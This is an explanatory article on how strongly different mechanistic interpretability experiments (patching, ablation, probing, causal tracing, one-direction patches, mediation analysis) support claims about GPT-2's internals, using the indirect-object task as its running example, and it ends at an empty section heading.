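# Levels of Evidence in Mechanistic Interpretability

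## The five claims and the experiments behind them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by what happens inside the network. Researchers take a trained model, read the numbers that pass through it, change some of them and measure what happens to the output. They then write sentences such as "this head moves the name to the output". The head is one small part of a language model, and the sentence sounds like a single finding. It contains at least five claims, and a researcher can be right about one of them and wrong about the next:

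1. A site carries causal information: replacing the numbers at this place in the network changes which name the model prefers.
2. A component mediates an effect: some of the influence that the prompt has on the answer passes through this head.
3. The weights implement a role: the head's own learned parameters perform the operation "copy the name".
4. An experiment has isolated a path: the head's signal reaches the output by the stated route, and not through some other part that reacts to it.
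5. The result generalises: what holds on the tested prompts also holds on other prompts, tasks, training runs or models.

Each of these is a level of evidence, meaning a kind of claim and the test that supports it. A result's licensed claim is the strongest claim it supports. The five levels combine distinctions that several papers draw separately. This division is a convenience, and the field has no official scale.

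### The parts of a transformer

Most language models today are transformers, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. The standard model for this kind of research is GPT-2 small, an old and very small OpenAI model with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer. Researchers refer to a head by layer and number, counting from zero, so head 9.6 is in the tenth layer.

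At every token position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. It starts as the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for its position. Each layer reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. Because components only add to the stream, the final vector is a sum of contributions, and a researcher can ask how much each one pushed the answer in a given direction.

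Attention heads are the only part of the model that moves information from one position to another. Each head has two separate products of weight matrices. The QK matrix (for query and key) determines where the head attends. For a current position i and an earlier position j, it gives a score, x_i · W_QK · x_j up to a scaling factor, and the head turns its scores into attention weights that sum to one. The OV matrix (for output and value) determines what the head writes. The head multiplies each earlier vector by W_OV, averages the results by attention weight, and adds the average to the stream at position i. Because the two matrices are separate, a head can attend strongly to "Mary" and write something that makes "Mary" less likely, as some heads in GPT-2 small do. A picture of where a head attends is therefore weak evidence about what it writes.

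The other main component is the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model rescales the final vector and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, which yields one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and normalising the results gives probabilities. If one token's logit exceeds another's by d, the first token is e^d times as probable, so a difference of 3 makes it about 20 times as probable.

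An activation is any vector that the model computes while processing an input. A site is a place where a researcher can read or replace an activation, such as the residual stream at one layer and position. A component is a part of the model that computes something, such as an attention head or an MLP layer. The weights are fixed after training, but activations change with the prompt, so even a successful experiment on activations can leave open what the same weights would compute from a different input.

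### The test case

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced indirect object identification (IOI), the task that most of the examples here rely on. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. The plausible wrong answer is "John", the subject, which appears twice. The simple rule of choosing the name that is not the subject of the last clause solves the task.

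They generated prompts from 15 templates, filled with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and ranked the correct name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Its average probability for the correct name was only 49%, since many other words can follow "gave a drink to". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses IOI as its test case, reports an accuracy of about 80% for the same model. That figure is probably lower because it requires the correct name to outscore every other word in the vocabulary, not just the wrong name.

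The task suits interpretability research because the answer is one token, the main wrong answer is obvious, and a researcher can change one part of the template while keeping the rest fixed. Wang and colleagues later described a circuit of 26 attention heads for the task. Head 9.6 is one of the heads said to copy the name.

### Patching

Activation patching starts from two matched prompts. The clean prompt is the one above. The corrupted prompt might differ by a single word, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the next word should be "John". Both prompts are in English, describe a gift, and should be followed by a name. The parts of the model that handle these shared features behave much the same in both runs, so swapping their activations changes little. This isolates the parts that track which name appears twice.

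*PatchLens* (2026) describes the procedure as three forward passes, a forward pass being one run of the model from input to output. For the pair above it goes as follows:

1. Run the clean prompt and save the activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference, still defined as "Mary" minus "John".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen site overwrite the activation with the saved clean one and let the model compute everything after it as usual.

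If the logit difference returns towards its clean value, the site held information that distinguishes the two prompts. In practice, researchers repeat the third pass for every layer and position, over many prompt pairs, and plot the results as a map.

The choice of corrupted prompt determines which parts of the model activation patching locates. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that handle the landmark. Patching in activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates the parts that handle the prompt's language, and may leave recall of the fact undisturbed. Similarly, in IOI, exchanging the roles of John and Mary traces which of them is the indirect object, while replacing all the names with new ones traces much more, including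 whether any name repeats.

Patching also runs in two directions. Denoising puts clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts corrupted activations into the clean run to test whether the clean activations they replace are necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a positive result in one direction does not imply a positive result in the other. Older papers also call this family of experiments interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation or causal mediation analysis, sometimes with small differences in meaning.

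### Ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what the model can no longer do well. The crudest version sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results. They suggest this is because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on the average output as if it were a constant. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes whatever varies across the set but keeps what is constant.

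The result of mean ablation depends on the reference set, the inputs used to compute the average. Every IOI sentence contains a repeated name, so an average over IOI sentences would preserve the information that a name is repeated, which the model needs for the task. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. Their ablation removed the repetition and the identity of the names but kept the information that a name belongs in that position. In a third version, resample ablation, the researcher substitutes the output from a different input, which is the same as noising.

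Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching rather than zero or mean ablation in most situations. When ablating a component damages the model's output, the component may matter for any property of the prompt, including that it is in English, and the damage does not show which. Patching between matched prompts controls for the properties they share. It also tends to keep the model closer to its normal states.

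### A recovery of 0.75

Researchers often put a patching result on a common scale, the share of the gap between the clean and the corrupted run that the patch restores:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the clean logit difference is 3, the corrupted one is −1, and the patched run gives 2. Recovery is (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75. The odds are about 20 to 1 for "Mary" in the clean run, a little under 3 to 1 for "John" in the corrupted run, and about 7 to 1 for "Mary" in the patched run. A recovery of 0 means that the patch left the logit difference unchanged, and 1 means that it restored the clean value. Recovery can fall below 0 if the patch pushes the model further towards "John", or exceed 1 if it raises the logit difference above the clean value.

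Not all papers report this ratio, and the same score of 0.75 can come from different experiments. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) gives the typical score as the difference between the patched and corrupted runs, which here would be 3. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) uses a recovery fraction with a different baseline. Quirke ablates a head, restores its own clean activation, and reports the share of the damage repaired.

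The recovery score is ambiguous even when everyone agrees on the formula. The logit difference rose by 3, which could mean that the logit for "Mary" went up, that the logit for "John" went down, or both. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a corrupted run usually puts a high probability on the wrong answer, so a patch that simply breaks the computation will lower that probability and look like progress. In the extreme case, a patch that makes all logits equal brings the logit difference to 0, and recovery is (0 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.25 even though no information about Mary was restored. If the corrupted value had been −3, the same patch would have scored 0.5. Looking at the two logits separately catches this and requires no extra computation.

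A recovery of 0.75 does not mean that the site makes up 75% of the mechanism. If two heads carry the same information, patching either one may restore most of the behaviour, so the recoveries of all the sites in a model can add up to far more than 1. Patching the residual stream at the last position after the last layer gives a recovery of 1 on every task, because the model computes its prediction from that vector alone. That score does not show where in the model the earlier computation happened. A denoising result also does not show whether the model needs the site.

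The patching result doesn't identify the operation the head performs. The head might copy "Mary" into the residual stream, write a signal about the correct name's position in the sentence for a later head to use, or write a signal against "John". All three accounts are compatible with 0.75. They differ in what the head's OV matrix should do to a name that hasn't appeared in this template, and in whether the head's signal reaches the logits directly or through other components. A single patch measures neither. The result also comes from one pair of prompts, one way of corrupting them and one metric, in one model.

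A careful researcher would write that, on this prompt pair, placing the clean activation at this site in the corrupted run restores three quarters of the logit difference. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) limits claims about head 9.6 in the same way. If patching the head shifts the answer, a researcher may say that intervening on it changes IOI behaviour under the tested conditions, but not that it is "the IOI mechanism" or that the effect should be expected on all IOI-like prompts.

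### Where the distinctions come from

Some of the vocabulary comes from the general study of causation. "Mediation" comes from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect travels through an intermediate variable. Vig and colleagues brought this method to language models in 2020. Joshi and colleagues take their terms from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguished between what observation can show, what intervention can show, and claims about how a particular case would have gone if something had been different.

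In their work on patching, Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish sufficiency from necessity, and a component's direct influence from its influence through other components. They treat each patching result as applying only to the prompts used to obtain it. In the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) divide reverse engineering into three steps: break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test those hypotheses. On that account, a role proposed after a successful patch is still a hypothesis.

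Several papers from 2026 argue that this last step is often missing. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue most directly, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, that ablating, patching or steering a component can establish that it is causally relevant, but that the same effect may fit several accounts of what the component computes. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of a method that re-expresses activations as a larger set of features, similarly notes that an intervention can succeed without recovering the computation that the unmodified model performs. Joshi and colleagues tried to measure the problem in a pilot study of 50 papers, with language models doing most of the annotation. In about half of the claims, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supports. The usual case was a patching result described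 with verbs like "performs" or "encodes". They caution that this concerns the wording and does not show that the findings are wrong.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, looked instead for the assumptions under which an experiment would identify a mechanism. None of the ten papers they read closely had a section stating these assumptions. They picked the ten by hand, so the result can't be generalized to the whole field, but the sample includes some of the field's best-known work.

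Researchers have not agreed on a common protocol for validating such claims. Quirke makes this point about the usual combination of ablation, patching and probes (classifiers that try to read a fact from the activations). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field's use for AI safety, describes how researchers still report incompatible metrics for different methods. As an example of the problems this can cause, Lan and colleagues cite two peer-reviewed studies that proposed contradictory mechanisms for the same behaviour. A third study showed that both were partly right and that their experimental methods had made the two impossible to compare.

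## A site carries causal information

A successful patch most directly supports the first level's claim, that a site carries causal information. If replacing the site's activation with one from another input moves the output towards that input's answer, the site carries information that distinguishes the two inputs, in a form the rest of the model can respond to.

The claim that a site carries causal information is easy to confuse with two others. One is that a classifier can read a fact from the site's activations, which can be true even if the model never uses that fact. The other is that the model computes the fact at that site, though the site may only pass along a fact computed elsewhere.

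### Information that the model does not use

To find out whether a fact is decodable from a site, researchers train a probe. They run the model on many inputs, save the activations at that site, label each activation with the fact, and train a simple classifier to predict the label. High accuracy on new inputs shows that the activations contain the information. But the probe is separate from the model, and the model itself may not use that information.

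Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT, an older Google model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They removed grammatical properties, one at a time, from the vectors that BERT passes to its word-prediction layer and checked whether BERT got worse at predicting words. To remove a property, they trained a linear probe to read it from the vectors, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until the probe did little better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

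| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Named-entity type | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% (13.2%) | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
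| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The probe usually identified whether a word starts or ends a phrase, yet deleting either kind of information did not harm word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had no detectable relation to how much removing the property harmed prediction, though six is a small sample.

The bottom row shows why the random control matters. A dependency label gives the grammatical relation between a word and the word it attaches to. Removing this information deleted 738 of the vector's 768 dimensions, and deleting 738 random directions did almost as much damage. The 87-point drop is therefore weak evidence that BERT needs dependency labels. The drop for coarse part of speech is much better evidence that BERT needs that information, because the random control caused a drop of only about 4 points.

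The phrase result applies only to this late point in the network. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries only in earlier layers. Their method also removes only what a linear probe can find. When they hid the words BERT had to predict, as in its training, removing phrase starts lowered performance by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for random directions. The effect is still tiny, given how easily a probe detects phrase starts.

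In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander and colleagues compared models trained on tasks that required a linguistic property, such as tense or the number of the subject, with models trained on tasks that did not. Probes decoded the property about equally well from both.

Conversely, an intervention can work where a decoder finds nothing. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors, which are average differences between a model's activations on prompts with worked examples of a task and on prompts without them. Adding such a vector to the residual stream can make the model perform the task, such as giving antonyms, with no examples in the prompt. To decode the answers, Nadaf used the logit lens, which applies the model's own unembedding matrix to intermediate layers. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked but the lens failed at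 every layer, and in 3 the lens worked but steering failed. A more flexible probe recovered the information in 5 of the 10 cases where only steering had worked.

The lens tests for the answer, such as "cold", while the added vector may carry something closer to the instruction "give the opposite", which could help explain the result. Nadaf also ran this lens test on prompts without the added vector, so there was no reason for that instruction to be present. Still, the result means that failing to decode one particular fact from a site can't rule out that the site has causal influence.

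### Why a patch can succeed at many layers

Even when the model uses the information at a site, it may have computed that information elsewhere. The residual stream makes this very common. In the IOI pair, the clean and corrupted prompts differ only in the name that begins the last clause. Before the first layer, the two runs are identical at every other position, so copying the clean vector into the name's position turns the corrupted run into the clean run, and recovery is exactly 1. The model hasn't computed anything yet, so the patch is equivalent to changing the name in the prompt. At the same depth, the last position holds the same vector in both runs, so patching it gives a recovery of 0.

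After the last layer, by contrast, patching the last position gives a recovery of 1, and patching the position of the repeated name gives 0, because no attention head remains to read from it. The model moves the information to the last position somewhere in between. Wang and colleagues found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that write a signal about the repeated name there. A map of residual-stream patches should therefore show high recovery at the repeated name in the early layers and at the last position in the late ones.

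Many sites on this map pass the test for carrying causal information, but most of them only relay it. Because the residual stream is a running sum, a patch after layer 6 carries over everything that layers 0 to 6 added at that position. High scores at ten layers in a row could therefore come from one computation before the first of them. Changes in the score between neighbouring layers are more useful. If recovery at the last position jumps across layer 8, something in layer 8 wrote the information there or moved it there from another position.

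### Causal tracing and the editing test

The best-known dispute over what a successful patch shows is about where language models store facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) used a form of denoising called causal tracing. In one example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The method then restores the clean activations at one token position, usually in several adjacent layers at once, and measures how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

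On average, the MLP layers in the early to middle part of the network had large effects at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues then built an editing method, ROME, which inserts a new fact by changing the output matrix of a single MLP layer. Edits worked best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, roughly where tracing had found large effects. They took this as confirmation that those MLP layers store the facts.

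That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether it holds for each fact separately. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, then an edit should work better at a layer with a large tracing effect for that fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. For each fact, they traced the MLP activations in windows of five layers, and used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers. They measured success by a rewrite score, the increase in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase:

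rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6% of the variance in rewrite scores. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. For many facts, tracing pointed to layers 1–3 or 16–20, but edits at layer 6 still succeeded.

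Most of the variance behind the 94.7% figure probably comes from failures at the last layer. Average rewrite scores were above 96% at every other tested layer, which left tracing little to predict there. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with another dataset, with GPT-2 XL, and with scores for whether an edit carried over to paraphrases and left related facts unchanged. They also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these, tracing explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variance. It helped most when the edit closely copied the tracing set-up, by training the model to give the true answer to a prompt with a noised subject.

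Their explanation is that information builds up gradually across layers, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. They don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong. Tracing identifies activations that carry a fact while the model runs, and editing identifies weights that can change the answer, but neither directly shows which weights held the fact before the edit. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where a fact is stored, although many earlier papers had used edits to support such claims. The experiments covered short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, and much larger models may behave differently.

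### Patching along one direction

Part of the reason why edits can work in the wrong place came from research on narrower patches. An activation holds many pieces of information at once, and to isolate one of them, researchers patch along a single direction. For a direction v of length 1, they replace only the part of the activation that lies along v:

patched = b + (a·v − b·v) v

Here b is the original activation and a is the activation from the other input. Distributed alignment search trains the direction v until the patch changes the output in the desired way.

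*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this can find a direction the model wasn't using. For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates, (u, d). The coordinate u varies with the input but doesn't affect anything later in the model. Changing d would change the output, but d is 0 for every input. One input gives a = (1, 0) and another gives b = (−1, 0).

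Replacing u alone gives (1, 0), and the output stays the same because nothing reads u. Replacing d alone swaps 0 for 0, which changes nothing. Replacing the whole activation also gives (1, 0) and has no effect. Patching along v = (1, 1)/√2, halfway between the two axes, does change the output. The projections a·v = 1/√2 and b·v = −1/√2 differ by √2, so the patch adds √2 · v = (1, 1) to b, giving (0, 1). The output changes because the coordinate d is now 1.

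The patch links u and d, so the difference in u changes d. The model never links them itself, and neither input produces the state (0, 1). The warning sign is that a patch along one direction has an effect while a patch of the whole activation, which includes that direction, has none.

An MLP layer's hidden activation can carry information that has no effect on later computation. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer computes 3,072 hidden values, and a matrix then maps them to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. The matrix therefore discards everything in a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the total.

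Makelov and colleagues tested for the effect in IOI, looking for the signal for whether the correct name came first or second in the sentence. They trained one direction in the hidden activations of MLP layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to the task, and another in the residual stream just after that layer. They tested both on sentences with new names and templates, and scored each patch by the share of the original logit difference it removed. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

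The MLP direction scored 46.7%. After Makelov and colleagues removed the part of it that cannot affect later layers, it scored 13.5%, and a patch of the whole MLP activation scored −8%. This matches the two-dimensional example fairly well. The direction in the residual stream scored 140.7%. It still scored 127.5% after they removed the part that the main name-copying heads cannot read, and a patch of the whole stream scored 123.6%. They recommend searching in the stream because, at the last position, all information from earlier layers has to pass through it. They also found that a direction with an even stronger effect existed after they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, so a working direction in that layer is not evidence that the layer learned anything relevant.

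The same paper connects this to the editing test. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit is close to an intervention along one direction of the MLP activation. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of that direction that does not affect later layers, rewrite scores fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore create a causal path through an MLP layer whether or not the layer stored the fact.

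### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who had developed distributed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Their main objection is that the removal test would also rule out directions that everyone agrees are genuine.

They show this on a tiny network from the original paper. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, which is x again. The third value clearly carries the signal. But some combinations of the second and third values cancel out in the output, and the direction (0, 0, 1) lies partly along one of these. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). If x is 1 and the patch comes from a run with x = 5, patching the third value correctly gives 5, but patching with what is left gives only 1.8,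 so the genuine direction counts as an illusion by that standard.

The result depends on whether the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) is rescaled to length 1 before patching, as is normally done. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the failure worse, but it gives an output of 5, so the genuine direction passes. The illusory direction in the same network, (1, 1, 0)/√2, then passes too, because what is left of it points the same way. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect and the genuine one keeps 20%. The removal test therefore cannot separate the two directions in this network with or without rescaling, so Wu and colleagues are right that it is not decisive by itself.

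They also argue that the MLP result is too weak to need explaining. The patch made the model prefer the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as a failure to find anything. They add that a score based on logit differences can exaggerate: a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as roughly a 50% reduction, though the model's answer is the same. This is true for a model that is almost undecided, but GPT-2 small begins this task with average odds of about 33 to 1 for the correct name. Removing 46.7% of the logit difference leaves odds of about 6 to 1, a large shift for one direction in a layer that otherwise contributes little. Their criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the training may have found a direction that only produces one particular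 answer.

The two groups agree on most of the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got success rates of about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. They also traced where the position signal appears. Success was 11% in the stream entering layer 8, 48% in the output of that layer's attention heads, and 69% in the stream leaving it, which suggests that the attention heads are the signal's main source.

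The arithmetic still holds, and so does the comparison with a patch of the whole component. Replacing all three hidden values in the tiny network transfers the signal completely, while replacing the whole activation in MLP layer 8 transfers nothing. Makelov and colleagues admit that the layer could instead contain two meaningful signals that normally cancel. They think this unlikely, partly because of the result with random weights, but have no ground truth to settle it. Either way, the patch shows that changing this direction can change the answer, but showing that the model uses the direction requires more evidence.

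### Controls and wording

Patching a whole site avoids the mixing problem inside that site because it inserts an activation that the model actually produced. The patch can still have an effect for uninteresting reasons, but three controls detect most of these.

- **Random site.** Repeat the patch at comparable sites chosen at random. If most of them recover as much, the chosen site isn't special. The two runs should differ at the control sites, since a patch between identical activations does nothing by construction.
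- **Source with the same answer.** Patch from a different prompt that calls for the same answer as the prompt being patched. For the corrupted IOI prompt, whose answer is "John", the source could be "When Mary and John went to the park, Mary handed a ring to". The logit difference should barely move. If it moves a lot, then swapping activations is disruptive in itself, or the site carries other differences between the sentences.
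- **Norm-matched vector.** Measure the length of the change that the patch makes to the activation, and add a random vector of that length instead. This shows how much a push of the same size does in an arbitrary direction. Since a patch that only breaks the computation can still score above 0, a recovery of 0.75 means more if random vectors score close to 0.

For a patch along one direction, researchers should also patch the whole component and compare the two effects.

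The wording should then match the test. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with a model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe on some layer predicts refusals, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. An earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. The same limits apply to the results above:

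| Result | Licensed claim | Not licensed |
|---|---|---|
| A probe reads the repeated name from a site | "The repeated name is decodable here." | "The model uses the repeated name here." |
| A patch at a site passes the controls | "On these prompt pairs, replacing this activation moves the output towards the source prompt's answer." | "The model works out the indirect object here." |
| A residual-stream patch works at ten layers in a row | "The stream at this position carries the difference through these layers." | "All ten layers take part in the computation." |
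| Restoring MLP activations brings back a fact | "These activations carry information that restores the answer." | "These weights store the fact", or "this is the best layer to edit." |
| A patch along one direction works, but a patch of the whole component does not | "Changing this direction can change the answer." | "The model represents the answer along this direction." |

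## A component mediates an effect

Patching the residual stream shows that information is present at a position, wherever the model computed it. A mediation claim states that a particular component, such as head 9.6, carries part of the effect that a change in the prompt has on the output. The claim has to specify that change, and the size of the part carried depends on what the rest of the model is doing during the measurement.

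### Direct and indirect effects

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) surveys interpretability as a search for mediators, which can be neurons, attention heads, whole layers or directions in a layer's output. The underlying definitions use runs in which the component's activation comes from a different prompt than the model's input. Let x be 1 for the clean prompt and 0 for the corrupted one. Let M(x) be the component's activation on prompt x, and let Y(x, m) be the model's output on prompt x when the component's activation is set to m. Ordinary runs give only Y(1, M(1)) and Y(0, M(0)). Patching gives the mixed cases, such as Y(1, M(0)), where the model runs on the clean prompt but one head has its activation from the corrupted one.

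- **Total effect:** Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)). Both the prompt and the component change.
- **Natural direct effect:** Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)). The prompt changes and the component stays in its corrupted state.
- **Natural indirect effect:** Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)). The component changes and the prompt stays corrupted.

Denoising measures the natural indirect effect, and dividing that by the total effect gives the recovery score.

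Suppose that Y = 2x + 3m + 4xm, and that the component simply passes the input on, so m = x. As x goes from 0 to 1:

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) | 9 |
| Natural direct effect | Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) | 2 |
| Natural indirect effect | Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0) | 3 |
| Interaction | 9 − 2 − 3 | 4 |

The interaction comes from the term 4xm, which is zero unless both the prompt and the component have changed, so it belongs to neither route alone. Noising the component sets m back to 0 and lowers the output by Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) = 7, because it removes the interaction along with the component's separate effect of 3. The component's share of the total is therefore 33% by denoising and 78% by noising. The two routes' shares sum to 56% by denoising (3 + 2 out of 9) and 144% by noising (7 + 6 out of 9).

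The list above follows Pearl in calling the 3 the natural indirect effect. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) instead call the 7 the natural indirect effect and the 3 the "pure" indirect effect. Because the naming varies, the terms "denoising effect" and "noising effect" are safer.

### Interaction in GPT-2 small

Interactions are hard to avoid in a transformer. A component adds its output to a stream that also carries everything else, and later layers respond to the sum in a nonlinear way. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that

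interaction = δ_M · H δ_B

where δ_M is how far the change of prompt moves the component's output, δ_B is how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and H is the average curvature of the final score as a function of the stream. If the later layers respond along a straight line, H is zero and so is the interaction. If the two prompts are very similar, δ_M and δ_B are small.

They measured this on 1,000 IOI prompt pairs in which the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names. Head 9.9, one of the main heads that copy the name, had a denoising effect of 2.575, the largest of all 144 heads. Its interaction was −2.281, so its noising effect was only 0.294, the twelfth largest. Restoring head 9.9 in the corrupted run helps a lot because no other head is copying the right name. In the clean run, other parts of the model make up for most of its loss.

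Noising and denoising also gave different results for many other heads. Across all heads in GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.509 with three-name corruption and 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation on IOI fell as low as 0.15. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name all ranked in the top 26 by noising, but only one of them did by denoising. These heads have an effect only when other heads that use their signal are also in their clean state.

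### Necessity and sufficiency

Heimersheim and Nanda compare such cases to logic gates. Suppose two heads are each active (1) in the clean run and inactive (0) in the corrupted run. If they form an OR gate, the heads are redundant, and the output is 1 if either is active. If they form an AND gate, the output is 1 only if both are active.

| Experiment | Change in output, OR | Change in output, AND |
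|---|---|---|
| Ablate one head in the clean run | 0 | −1 |
| Ablate both heads in the clean run | −1 | −1 |
| Restore one head in the corrupted run | +1 | 0 |
| Restore both heads in the corrupted run | +1 | +1 |

Ablating one head at a time would miss both redundant heads, and restoring one at a time would miss both jointly required heads. A null result from only one of these tests is therefore weak evidence that a head is not involved. When ablation and restoration have effects of the same size, the interaction is zero, and the researcher can report one number.

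The effects of large groups of heads can be even further from additive, in ways that scores for single heads would not predict. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the outputs of all 26 heads in the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while replacing all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. Replacing the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit's outputs had already been replaced, because those 118 heads then pushed the output towards the wrong name.

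### What replaces the component

Zero, mean and resample ablation replace a component's output with different values, so they measure different effects. For example, a head might add 10 to the logit difference on the clean prompt, 9 on the corrupted prompt, and 9.5 on average over a reference set, while nothing else in the model reacts to the ablation.

- **Zero ablation** lowers the score by 10. It tests how much the output depends on the head writing anything at all.
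- **Mean ablation** lowers it by 0.5. It tests how much the output depends on what sets this prompt apart from the average of the reference set.
- **Resample ablation**, using the corrupted prompt, lowers it by 1. It tests how much the output depends on what sets the clean prompt apart from that particular prompt.

Only resample ablation matches the mediation formulas, because M(0) is the component's activation on a specific prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that no input produces the mean activation, so mean ablation does not yield these effects. Zero ablation has the same problem, and here it would also attribute to the head 9 units that are unrelated to the difference between the prompts. Zero ablation is still useful for practical questions, such as whether a developer could delete the head.

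### Self-repair

Every measure so far lets the rest of the model respond to the intervention. This response often restores part of what the intervention removed, which researchers call self-repair. Wang and colleagues observed it in IOI, where other heads compensated after they knocked out the heads that copy the name. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues named it the Hydra effect. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda linked part of it to normalisation. The model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each component reads it, so removing one large contribution scales up the remaining ones.

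In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) review these findings and measure how much self-repair can hide. When they ablated the three main name-copying heads in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. This small drop understates the three heads' importance, because the direct contribution of eight backup heads roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues held the backups at their pre-ablation outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

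To find such backups, they ablated each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once with the main heads already removed, and ranked the heads by how much larger the effect was the second time. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that uses only the intact model. As a control, they first removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage. The success rate fell to about 40%, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing. Normalisation does not explain the ranking's success, because fixing the rescaling at its original values raised the rate to 98.3%.

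This method requires already knowing the main heads, and the evidence outside IOI is weaker. The ranking agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests on other sets of heads and prompts, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12. Even in IOI, the label "backup" covers several kinds of behaviour. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backups that most resemble the main heads had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were ablated. Head 10.2 did behave like a backup, since its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the main heads were ablated. Under the same ablation, head 11.2 went from hurting the task by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

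### Searching over sets of heads

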